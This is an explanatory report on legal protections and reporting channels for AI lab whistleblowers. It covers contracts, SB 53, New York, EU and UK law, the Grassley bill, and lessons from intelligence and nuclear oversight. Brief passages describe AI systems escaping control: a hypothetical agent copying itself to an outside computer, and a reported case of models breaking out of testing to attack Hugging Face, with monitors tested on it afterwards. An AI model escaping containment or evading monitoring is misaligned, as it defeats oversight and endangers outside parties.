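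Britain's newer reforms mostly concern harassment. After a former DeepMind employee published an open letter several years ago, the columnist Olson argued that harassment is neither sensitive corporate information nor a trade secret, and urged the company to remove confidentiality clauses from harassment settlements. Similarly, the NDA section of the Employment Rights Act 2025 voids terms that stop workers from speaking about harassment or discrimination, or about how the employer responded, except in agreements that ministers exempt by regulation. The section would not help an engineer who is worried about a model's safeguards.

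### How arbitration hides disputes

A contract can keep a dispute out of public view without mentioning secrecy. Under a mandatory arbitration clause, which American employees usually sign when they join, a worker gives up the right to sue and takes any claim to a private arbitrator instead.

Suppose the safety engineer's company fires her over the memo about the skipped test. In court, her complaint would normally be a public document. A reporter could read that a manager had ordered a false record, other employees could recognize the pattern, and a judge's ruling would guide later cases. In arbitration, outsiders would probably see none of this. The hearing is private, the decision sets no precedent, and a court can overturn it only on narrow grounds. California requires arbitration firms to publish some data on employment cases, including the employer's name and who won, but not the facts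 behind the claim.

The US Supreme Court held in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018) that employers may use arbitration clauses to make workers bring claims individually rather than as a group. But since 2022 employees have been able to take sexual harassment claims to court despite such a clause, and staff at publicly traded companies can do the same with certain whistleblower claims about fraud. Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a 2025 federal bill, would give AI whistleblowers the same right. An arbitration clause also doesn't stop anyone from reporting to a government agency. British employers generally can't use these clauses to keep staff out of employment tribunals, whose hearings are normally public.

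### A model agreement, clause by clause

Because these laws leave many gaps, a company that wants its staff to be able to report dangers has to write that permission into its contracts. The agreement below would replace both the confidentiality terms staff sign when they join and the papers they sign when they leave. A lawyer would need to adapt it to local law.

> 1. You must keep secret the items listed in the attached workplace rule, and anything else we have described to you in writing as secret, with a reason and an end date. Your duty to keep an item secret ends if it becomes public without a breach by you. Evidence that someone broke the law or misled the public about safety is not secret just because it appears in a secret document.

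The attached rule, introduced earlier, replaces "All internal information is confidential" with a list of specific secrets. A company that gives up the catch-all phrase loses its protection for anything its lawyers failed to foresee. It may also worry that a gap in the list will look careless, since a trade secret's owner must take reasonable steps to protect it. But trade-secret law applies whether or not the contract lists an item, and the company can add a new project to the list with a short written notice. It would still lose some protection, because staff could discuss a reorganization unless someone had written down a reason to keep it secret.

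> 2. You may report a concern, with the secret details needed to understand it, to a government agency, our board of directors, your own lawyer, or an outside evaluator on the attached list. You do not have to ask or tell us. You may not send copies of model weights, and you may send working attack methods only to a recipient who can store them safely. You may discuss your concern with anyone else, including a journalist, if you leave out the secret details. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), you are not liable under trade-secret law for giving a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, or for including it in a court filing made under seal.

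Managers would lose the chance to hear about a problem first, and they could often fix it faster than a regulator. A good internal channel can still attract most reports, but making it compulsory would let a manager who ordered a false record delay the complaint about him. Security staff have a better objection, that an agency's email can be hacked, and the clause's condition on attack methods is there to address it. The SEC might see even that condition as impeding a report, so the company should apply it only to material that would help an attacker. A complaint about securities fraud will rarely need such material.

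The list of evaluators also protects the company. OpenAI and the three researchers it dismissed in 2026 disagreed about what the researchers' jobs allowed them to share with outsiders, and a written list would have narrowed that disagreement.

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2024 by Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, asks companies not to retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks, even publicly if other channels have failed. The model agreement gives less protection than this because a published attack method can't be recalled. An employee whose regulator ignores her could still tell a newspaper what the danger is, but not how to cause it.

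> 3. You may criticize us, now and after you leave. You may not claim to speak for us.

Companies reasonably worry about criticism from insiders, because the public gives it extra weight and the company may be unable to rebut a misleading claim without revealing secrets. But defamation law already covers false statements of fact that damage a company's reputation, and a ban on criticism also silences accurate critics.

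The most defensible non-disparagement clause is a mutual one that ends a bitter personal dispute, because the employee may also want protection from her former boss's remarks. OpenAI kept its mutual clauses in 2024. But the employees with enough influence to negotiate a mutual clause are often senior and may know the most about what went wrong. Both sides can get most of the same benefit by agreeing on a factual reference for future employers.

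> 4. Equity you have earned is yours. We will not cancel or reduce it, or exclude you from a sale open to other holders, because of something you said or declined to sign.

If an engineer gives a rival a training method worth hundreds of millions of dollars, the company can sue her and, if it wins, collect from her shares like any other creditor. A judge, rather than the company, then decides whether she broke the agreement. A company could argue that equity is the only effective deterrent because no engineer could pay for that much damage, but a lawsuit also puts her equity at risk. The clause mentions sales because shares in a private company are hard to sell without the company's permission.

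> 5. Either of us may take a dispute to court. Whoever files a document containing secrets will ask the judge to seal the secret passages. We will use arbitration only if you agree to it after the dispute begins. You may accept any whistleblower award.

Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper, sometimes for the employee too, and this clause still lets the employee choose it. Companies also fear that a lawsuit will expose technical secrets. Sealing part of a filing addresses most of that concern, though a judge may refuse to seal it or a clerk may make a mistake. The company would no longer be protected from embarrassment or from other employees discovering that they have the same complaint.

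> 6. If we offer you severance pay, we may ask you to give up legal claims in return, but we will not ask you to accept new limits on what you may say. You will have 21 days to decide, and you may show the offer to anyone.

Employers like to keep severance terms private so that the next person to leave doesn't ask for the same amount. That is a normal commercial interest, but it is a reason to set consistent terms rather than hide them. OpenAI's ban on mentioning its exit agreement kept departing staff from discussing it with each other, which helped the agreement stay in use.

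> 7. This agreement replaces any stricter promise you have made to us about secrecy or criticism.

Without the last clause, a company could announce generous terms for new hires while its most experienced employees remained bound by the old ones, as at Google DeepMind. People who have already left need a signed release. In England the company can grant one by deed, a formal document that binds it even if the former employee gives nothing in return. The company would give up silence it had sometimes paid for, and would have to track down people who had left over several years.

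## Which safety reports the law protects

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the dangers that worry AI staff involve no illegal conduct. Kokotajlo and his co-signers described this gap in their 2024 letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

The signatories asked AI companies to make four commitments:

1. Do not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with equity that staff have already earned.
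2. Give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise.
3. Let staff raise concerns about risks openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories accepted that once a company has an adequate anonymous process, staff should try it first. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public. But a company can refuse or withdraw such commitments, so employees also need to know what protection the law offers.

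### Four questions to ask of each law

Each law sets conditions on a report's content, its recipient and the reporter's belief, and also limits who may claim protection. An employee who fails to meet any one of these four conditions usually has no claim.

| Law | Who is protected | What they may report | To whom | Belief required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | Violations of a statute, rule or regulation | Government agencies; a boss; a colleague able to investigate or fix the problem | Reasonable cause |
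| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of the act's safety duties | The state attorney general; federal authorities; a boss; another such employee able to investigate or fix the problem | Reasonable cause |
| New York Labor Law 740 (includes violations of the RAISE Act from 2027) | Current and former employees; individual contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor; public bodies, usually after trying to tell the employer | Reasonable belief |
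| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US) | Staff of public companies and some of their contractors | Securities, bank, mail and wire fraud; violations of SEC rules | A supervisor; federal agencies; Congress | Reasonable belief |
| Dodd-Frank Act (US) | People who report to the SEC | Securities violations | The SEC | Reasonable belief |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, with Article 87 of the AI Act | Workers, contractors, trainees, volunteers and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU law | The employer; authorities; the public, on conditions | Reasonable grounds to think the information true |
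| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | Workers, including agency staff and some contractors | Crime, breach of a legal duty, danger to anyone's health or safety, and some other wrongs | The employer; a lawyer; listed regulators; others, on stricter conditions | Reasonable belief, including that the report is in the public interest |

A reasonable belief can be wrong. An engineer who misreads a test log is still protected if the log would have worried a sensible colleague with the same knowledge.

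### California's two statutes

Section 1102.5 covers employees in every industry, and it applies even if reporting the problem is part of the employee's job. But it protects a report only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that somebody broke a law or regulation.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, makes that limit matter less by making more conduct illegal. It applies to frontier developers, which are those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and none of any size may make a materially false statement about catastrophic risk from its models. If a large developer's framework requires a final biology test, skipping the test breaks state law, and section 1102.5 protects any California employee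 who reports it to a government agency. In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for lab staff, Kodama and Chen (2026) list false statements and breaches of a published safety policy as examples of what any employee may report.

SB 53 also protects reports of danger where nobody has broken a law, but only if they come from a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and theft of model weights that causes death, injury or property damage. A biosecurity tester clearly qualifies, and a security engineer who guards the weights probably does. A researcher who trains models and sometimes comments on safety may not. Late amendments narrowed this group, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created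 Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). An earlier draft also covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, which LawAI approved of in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*.

The danger has to be very large. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

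- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

A risk of these deaths is enough, so an employee doesn't have to wait until they happen. But the final list would still exclude LawAI's example of a model that gives excellent guidance on bombing a crowd with conventional explosives, however many people the bombing might kill. The act also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so it would not help a researcher who objects to a lawful Pentagon contract.

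SB 53 also protects reports to only a few recipients. The list leaves out the state's Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the companies' own incident reports. SB 53 therefore doesn't protect a researcher who warns the office about a danger that breaks no law, although a researcher who reports a violation there can use section 1102.5. The list also leaves out journalists, outside evaluators and campaign groups.

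SB 53 prohibits any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report to one of the listed recipients, or a report protected by section 1102.5. A contract that forbids her to talk to a newspaper about a danger does not violate the act. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), an opinion article by two whistleblower lawyers, wrongly describes the act as prohibiting confidentiality agreements that would stop employees from "speaking publicly". An employee who relied on the article and spoke publicly could lose her job and have no claim under SB 53.

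The contract ban is still an improvement. LawAI had warned that the earlier draft, which mentioned only a "rule, regulation, or policy", probably would not reach an individual NDA. The final text adds "contract". Engineers outside safety work don't get this benefit, because the ban on gag rules in section 1102.5 uses the same wording as that draft. They could argue that a standard NDA signed by every recruit is a policy, but they would have to persuade a judge.

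If a company fires a covered employee a month after she writes to the attorney general, she must show that her report was probably a contributing factor. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge may issue a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider how the firing might frighten her colleagues. She can recover legal fees if she wins. The two lawyers writing for Bloomberg Government rightly criticized the act for not expressly providing compensation for lost income or distress, although it leaves her free to seek remedies under other laws.

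### New York and federal securities law

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53 but with more detailed safety frameworks, so it too will give staff more violations to report. The state's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of the Labor Law, already protects New York staff who report dangers that break no law. It covers any "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. An employee must usually make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body, but she can skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent or she reasonably expects managers to destroy evidence.

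*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) treats New York as the exception among states, but at least one other state has a comparable law. LawAI describes an Illinois statute that protects good-faith reports of similar dangers. A lab's staff in New York or Chicago may therefore have broader protection than colleagues doing the same work in San Francisco, where most of the industry is.

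Federal securities law helps whistleblowers only if a safety problem also involves deceiving investors or breaking an SEC rule. In their complaint to the SEC, OpenAI's whistleblowers argued that failing to meet public safety commitments misled investors. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* that, under this reasoning, staff at a company that never made a safety promise would have no broken promise to report, however dangerous its models were.

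The Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only people who have already reported to the SEC. An engineer who tells her manager and is fired before reporting to the SEC has to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley, which mainly covers public companies such as Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent.

### European and British law

Since August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the Whistleblower Directive to reports of violations of the act. The directive protects more categories of people than any other law discussed here, including self-employed contractors and suppliers' staff. But it protects only reports of breaches, so it has the same gap as section 1102.5, though the AI Act's duties on safety and risk management narrow it.

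The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice goes further. Companies that signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, promised not to retaliate against people who inform the authorities about systemic risks, even if no one has broken a law. These risks include harmful manipulation, which SB 53 leaves out. The European AI Office, which supervises the largest models, has an online tool for these reports.

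British law has protected some reports of dangers that break no law since 1999. A worker may report that the health or safety of any individual "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". This wording is much broader than SB 53's, because danger to one person is enough. However, in *Kraus v Penta*, an appeal tribunal read "likely", in the clause on breaches of legal duties, as meaning more probable than not. A DeepMind researcher who puts the chance of a disaster at 5 percent might fail that test, even though such a risk would be alarming. She would do better to report that a safeguard has already failed and what users can now do as a result.

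### The proposed federal law

Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect staff throughout the United States who report dangers even when no law has been broken. Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation* sets out its terms. Current and former employees and independent contractors could report what they reasonably believe to be violations of federal law involving AI, security failures that could let someone steal the technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people inside the company with authority to act. Whistleblowers who won a retaliation case could get their jobs back with double back pay, and no contract could waive their rights. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* notes that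 the bill, unlike SB 53, is not limited to frontier developers. The bill offers no financial rewards for reporting.

Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and Congress had not enacted it by early December 2026. Its best chance came in June, when Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's version was still the one from its Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). If the defense bill doesn't include the amendment, sponsors will have to start again in January, when a new Congress begins and Democrats take over the majority (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). The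 new majority may not hurt the bill, which has sponsors from both parties. But in a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and its allies listed whistleblower protection as important without including it in their minimum demands for a federal AI law.

Congress could also weaken protection for staff by overriding state AI laws. A House draft from June would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a Senate draft would also override them, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Transparency International U.S. (2025) and other groups warned in a letter opposing such plans that whistleblowers would keep only "the right to report violations of laws that no longer exist". Section 1102.5 might survive, but an engineer who reported a breach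 of her company's safety framework would no longer be reporting a violation of state law.

Supporters of the Grassley bill want changes. The most detailed list comes from Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*:

| Proposed change | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Drop the words about failing to respond appropriately | A whistleblower must prove both the danger and the poor response |
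| Cover violations of state AI laws | Most specific AI safety duties are in state law |
| Cover anyone given access to a system under a written agreement | Outside evaluators are not the lab's employees or contractors |
| Ban gag terms outright | The bill helps only after someone has spoken |
| Name equity as something companies may not take away | Courts may treat unvested shares as too speculative |
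| Presume retaliation if punishment follows within 90 days | Motive is hard to prove |
| Fine companies up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue per violation | Back pay is trivial to a large lab |

The first change matters most. As the bill stands, a company could answer a claim by arguing that almost any response, such as a meeting or a new filter, was appropriate. Courts would need years to settle what "appropriate" means. The bill would punish a company only for retaliating against the person who reported a problem, not for having the problem, though a company might still object to staff going to Washington over something it is already fixing.

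The 90-day presumption is more debatable, since a poor performer who expects to be fired could file a report to gain time. The company could still rebut the presumption, which should be easy if the manager has good records from before the report.

### Reports to safety groups and the press

Finally, Gitau and colleagues want the bill to protect public disclosure when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when a danger is imminent and serious. This is the hardest of their requests to judge.

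LawAI gave good reasons for the law not to protect every disclosure about frontier models. If it did, a company could obtain a rival's weights by hiring someone with access to them, and developers would then have less reason to invest in research. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help a criminal or a foreign government reproduce it. LawAI suggested designating a government office that can store reports securely, and thought that protecting only reports made to that office might ease companies' fears about their secrets.

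These reasons apply to weights, training methods and working attacks, but hardly to the statement that a company skipped its final safety test. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, who signed the 2024 letter, similarly separated trade secrets, which would help another organization copy a system, from the larger body of other confidential information, such as internal discussions and safety measures that give no competitive advantage. Wilson and colleagues, who oppose protecting public disclosure of trade secrets, also doubted that a finding of serious risk is necessarily a trade secret.

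The main argument for wider protection is that official channels can fail, since staff may not know about them or trust them. Wilson and colleagues quoted one AI employee who thought anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for an urgent concern, but would have preferred a structured channel. Another had never heard of a government channel and believed using one would breach a confidentiality agreement. A few anonymous quotations can't show how common these views are, but the second employee's mistake is easy to make after signing a broad NDA.

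Officials can also be slow. Wilson and colleagues reported that a federal investigation prompted by the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett took nearly four years. An AI company can release several generations of models in that time. An agency may also have no power to stop a danger that breaks no law, and publicity may then be the only way to put pressure on the company.

Britain deals with this by making the test stricter as the audience gets wider. A worker who tells her employer needs only the basic reasonable belief. To tell a regulator on the official list, she must also reasonably believe that the matter falls within its remit and that the information is substantially true. To tell anyone else, such as a newspaper, she must believe the information substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must meet at least one of these conditions:

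- she reasonably expects punishment if she tells her employer or a listed regulator;
- there is no listed regulator for the matter, and she reasonably expects her employer to hide or destroy the evidence;
- she has already told her employer or a listed regulator substantially the same thing.

Reporting outside the company must also be reasonable in all the circumstances, including who receives the report, how serious the problem is and what the employer did about any earlier report. If the problem is exceptionally serious, the employee doesn't have to meet the three conditions, but reporting outside must still be reasonable.

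This test meets the 2024 letter's fourth request fairly well, because it lets staff go public after other routes fail without making the press the normal first step. Its weakness is that a worker learns whether her choice was reasonable only when a tribunal decides, perhaps two years after she loses her job. The EU directive is more predictable. It protects public disclosure if the authorities have not taken appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. It also protects public disclosure where there is an imminent danger to the public or a risk of retaliation.

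Safety groups deserve different treatment from newspapers because an evaluator can keep a report secret instead of publishing it. Britain's list of approved recipients already includes a charity, the NSPCC, for reports about the welfare of children. American lawmakers could likewise list evaluators that meet security standards and give reports to them the same protection as reports to a regulator. A listed group would become a target for spies, and one that depends on a lab for access might be reluctant to act on a complaint about that lab. Both problems seem manageable if the list is short and the groups must pass serious complaints to a government office.

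The best rule for disclosures to the press would combine the EU's deadlines with a limit on what employees can reveal. After three months of official inaction, or sooner in an emergency, the law would protect an employee who publicly described the danger and the company's response to it. It would not protect her for publishing model weights, training methods or working attacks. Companies would object that employees will misjudge what is hazardous, and some employees will. But under present law, a careful employee who reveals only that a test was skipped can have as little protection as one who publishes a working attack.

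### Three employees

Suppose a freelancer in Oakland who tests models for a lab finds that one gives expert help with a nerve agent, and a manager tells her to leave the finding out of her results. SB 53 doesn't protect her, because she is not an employee. CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that Section 1102.5 also covers only employees. However, California law treats many nominal freelancers as employees, and she might be one. She would probably be protected if she worked in New York or Paris, and the Grassley bill would cover her anywhere in the United States.

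The safety engineer who wrote the memo about the skipped test is in a much better position. She is a covered employee, and a model that helps users with dangerous biology could meet the catastrophic threshold, so she can write to the attorney general. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) warns that a company might argue that an employee like her was only doing her job. Section 1102.5 expressly rules out that defense, but SB 53 does not address it, so she should report the false test record as a violation of law as well as describe the danger. If she sends the same letter to an outside evaluator, neither statute protects that copy.

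The last employee maintains the lab's payment systems in San Francisco. He notices in a server log that an AI agent has copied itself to an outside computer, and he tells his boss. He doesn't assess or manage safety risks, so SB 53's protection for reports of danger doesn't cover him. Section 1102.5 protects him only if he reasonably believes that someone broke a law. If the lab promised in its published framework to contain its agents, or if an executive has told the public that none ever escaped, he probably has a case. Otherwise the company may be able to fire him for the warning, even though he told only his boss. New York law would protect the same warning if he reasonably believed that the escaped agent posed a substantial and specific danger to the public.

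## Building channels that can carry secret information

A law can protect an engineer's report to the state attorney general without giving her a secure way to send it. If she writes only that users can get past the model's biology filter, her manager can reply that the method rarely works, and an official with no training in biology can't tell who is right. Including prompts that work would settle the argument, but anyone who broke into the official's email would then have them too.

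The recipient of such a report therefore has to be cleared to read hazardous detail, able to store it safely, able to act on it (for instance by ordering a test or delaying a launch), and independent of the person it accuses. The engineer's manager can read everything and could order the test, but he told her team to falsify the record. A newspaper reporter is independent of him but has no safe place to store a working attack. US intelligence agencies and the nuclear industry have both spent decades trying to build channels that meet all these conditions.

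### Secret complaints in US intelligence

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives staff and contractors of intelligence agencies a way to take a complaint that contains secret information to Congress. The complaint must raise an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, or a false statement to Congress, but not a disagreement about policy. The complaint goes first to an inspector general, an official who investigates the agency from within and answers partly to Congress. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the House and Senate intelligence committees, whose members and cleared staff can read it in secure rooms.

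If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the employee may approach the committees herself. But she must first tell the agency head, through the inspector general, and follow the agency head's directions on how to do it securely.

The agency head is the weak point in this route. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence consulted the Justice Department and didn't forward it within seven days. The committees received it only after the inspector general told them it existed, about a month after he had sent it to the director. Congress has since given the inspector general sole authority to decide what counts as urgent.

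Despite its title, the 1998 act didn't ban retaliation. President Obama filled part of that gap in 2012 with Presidential Policy Directive 19, which forbids agencies from punishing intelligence employees for using approved channels. The ban covers decisions about security clearances, and an employee who loses her clearance usually loses her job. Congress later wrote similar protections into law and extended them to contractors. An employee who loses her agency's internal review can ask for a review by a panel of three inspectors general, but the panel can only recommend a remedy to the agency head.

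Federal law also requires the government's secrecy agreements to state that they don't override employees' rights to report to Congress or an inspector general. The standard agreement for access to classified information includes this statement. The reporting clause in the model agreement does the same for AI staff, and a company could easily add the regulator's phone number.

Figures on how well these protections work are scarce and discouraging. In 2018 the Daily Beast described an unfinished review by the intelligence community's inspector general that had examined 190 retaliation claims at six agencies. The agencies had upheld one, after 742 days. Many of the other claims may have been weak, but a success rate of about half a percent would not reassure someone deciding whether to report.

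### What happened to Thomas Drake

Thomas Drake, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), used nearly every approved channel. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, he came to believe that the agency was wasting a fortune on a data-analysis program called Trailblazer, and that it had rejected a cheaper system with better privacy protections. He also thought its new domestic surveillance was illegal. He reported these concerns to his superiors, the agency's lawyers, its inspector general and congressional investigators.

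In September 2002, three former NSA officials and a congressional staff member complained about Trailblazer to the Defense Department's inspector general, and Drake became a main source for the audit that followed. The audit took until December 2004 and largely agreed that the NSA was spending money inefficiently. The auditors could recommend changes but could not stop the program, which the agency abandoned in 2006.

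By then Drake had begun writing to a reporter at the *Baltimore Sun*. He said he gave her only unclassified information. FBI agents searched his home in 2007, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, five of them for keeping secret documents. The prosecutors dropped all ten charges in June 2011, days before the trial, in return for a guilty plea to a misdemeanor, misusing an agency computer. A judge sentenced him to a year's probation and community service.

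Official channels contributed to Drake's trouble, but he also went to the press, so his case doesn't show that prosecutors pursue people merely for using those channels. Jane Mayer reported in the *New Yorker* in 2011 that, by Drake's account, three of the five documents were among the papers he had retained from the inspector general's inquiry. John Crane, a former senior official in the inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues had helped reveal Drake's identity to the Justice Department.

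An AI company can let staff deposit evidence inside the reporting channel and give them a dated receipt, so that nobody has to take files home to prove what they reported. The receipt should list the files without describing their contents.

### How nuclear workers report a hazard

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act protects nuclear workers who raise safety concerns with their employer or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or who refuse to do something illegal. A worker who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. California's SB 53 places a burden of proof on employers similar to the one in Section 211.

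The act also keeps the hazard separate from the employment dispute. The NRC may not delay dealing with a substantial safety hazard because a retaliation case is pending. If the worker loses that case, the NRC may not treat the loss as evidence that the plant is safe. AI laws should copy this rule, because a researcher whom a company had good reason to fire may still be right about its model.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received several hundred allegations a year through its allegation program in the 2010s. A worker can speak to an inspector stationed at the plant or call a hotline. Within about 30 days, NRC staff meet to decide how to handle the allegation, and the agency writes to the worker setting out her concerns as it understands them, so that she can correct any mistake. The NRC can inspect the plant itself or ask the owner to investigate. It normally avoids asking the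 owner if that could reveal her identity, or if the managers she accused would control the investigation. When the NRC has finished, it writes to her again with its findings.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has staff with security clearances, technical experts and the power to shut down reactors, yet it has still missed problems. In 1992 George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, began objecting that one reactor's operators were moving all its hot fuel into a storage pool at once, which the plant's safety analysis didn't allow. NRC staff had known about the practice for years. Galatis petitioned the agency in 1995, and *Time* put his story on its cover in March 1996. By the end of that month all three Millstone reactors were shut. The NRC then ordered the owner to hire an independent monitor of how it treated employees' concerns before it could restart the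 reactors. A regulator could impose the same condition on an AI company that had punished staff for raising warnings.

The NRC has a procedure for disagreements among its own staff, called the differing professional opinion. An employee submits a written technical objection, and a panel, usually of three people, reviews it. The employee can propose candidates for one panel seat. A senior official then gives a written decision, which the employee can appeal. Michael Peck, a former inspector at California's Diablo Canyon plant, used the procedure in 2013 to argue that the reactors should stay shut until their owner proved that they could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The NRC rejected his objection and his appeal, but it gave him technical reasons that other engineers could examine.

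Many disputes at AI companies resemble Peck's more than Galatis's, because qualified people can interpret the same test results differently without anyone breaking a rule. Such disputes need a decision on the evidence more than an investigation of anyone's conduct.

The NRC also bans contracts that discourage safety reports. Before the ban, Joseph Macktal, an electrician who worked on the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, settled a retaliation claim for $35,000 on terms that restricted his testimony about safety. In 1990 the agency prohibited any employment agreement or settlement that would "prohibit, restrict, or otherwise discourage" a worker from giving it safety information. The rule goes further than SB 53, which bans only contracts that prevent a report.

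### What AI companies offer

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to run an internal channel through which covered employees can anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act's safety duties. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report.

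That exclusion doesn't extend to managers below officer level, so the engineer's manager could still take part in the inquiry unless the company's own rules kept him out. The act also sets no deadline for finishing an investigation. Its civil penalties of up to $1 million don't apply to a company that fails to run the channel, although an employee could sue. Since directors must see the reports themselves, a company should put working attack methods in an annex so that not every director receives a copy of them.

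OpenAI opened an anonymous reporting service, the Integrity Line, in April 2024. Its January 2026 Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2026) divides reports into two kinds, one of which is misconduct, including breaking the law or intentionally breaking the company's AI safety policies. The compliance team aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest before assigning an investigator, and normally gives an update within 30 days.

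OpenAI reviews an "AI safety concern", such as a weak safeguard or a gap in testing, but does not consider the review a formal investigation. Compliance staff and technical experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can refer the matter to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's safety committee. The policy sets no deadline for the review.

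An employee's choice of words can therefore determine how fast the company responds. Under these rules, the engineer should report the false test record as misconduct. If she called it a gap in testing, her report might get only the slower review.

OpenAI's policy was the most comprehensive any frontier developer had published, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). But AIWI found no commitment in it to SB 53's monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors, and no right of appeal. OpenAI may provide all of these anyway, but an employee can't tell from the policy whether it does.

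Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three internal channels: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for safety concerns, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In December 2025, Anthropic published its rules for reporting such violations, which AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) called a partial policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) noted that Anthropic had given further details in a survey, including how it protects confidentiality. Because the anonymous channel covers only violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic should tell staff where to report dangers that the policy doesn't mention.

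As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published whistleblowing policies, according to AIWI. The companies may have good internal systems, but job applicants and regulators cannot compare them.

### The warnings at OpenAI

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, months before those models broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no safeguards in response.

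The Times saw the messages, so there is good evidence of the exchange, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards comes only from the employees. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company has internal channels for safety reports and takes all of them seriously, according to 凤凰网's Chinese summary of the Times report, *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). He also acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve its security practices faster. In October, 20 House Democrats complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered a lawmaker's earlier questions, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026).

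Nobody can know whether acting on the emails would have prevented the intrusion, but better monitoring would probably have helped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's technical report described several warning signs the company had missed. Constantin wrote that when OpenAI replayed the incident to its new monitors, they flagged it more than 30 hours before the breach. This test was easier than live detection because the engineers who built the monitors already knew what had gone wrong.

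The emails reached people who could read any secret in the company and could have slowed the tests, but who were not independent of the launch schedule. OpenAI's formal review of safety concerns might not have corrected this, because reviewers mainly check whether the right people decided with enough information. Senior executives had read the warning and made a decision, so a reviewer could have closed the case without judging whether the decision was safe.

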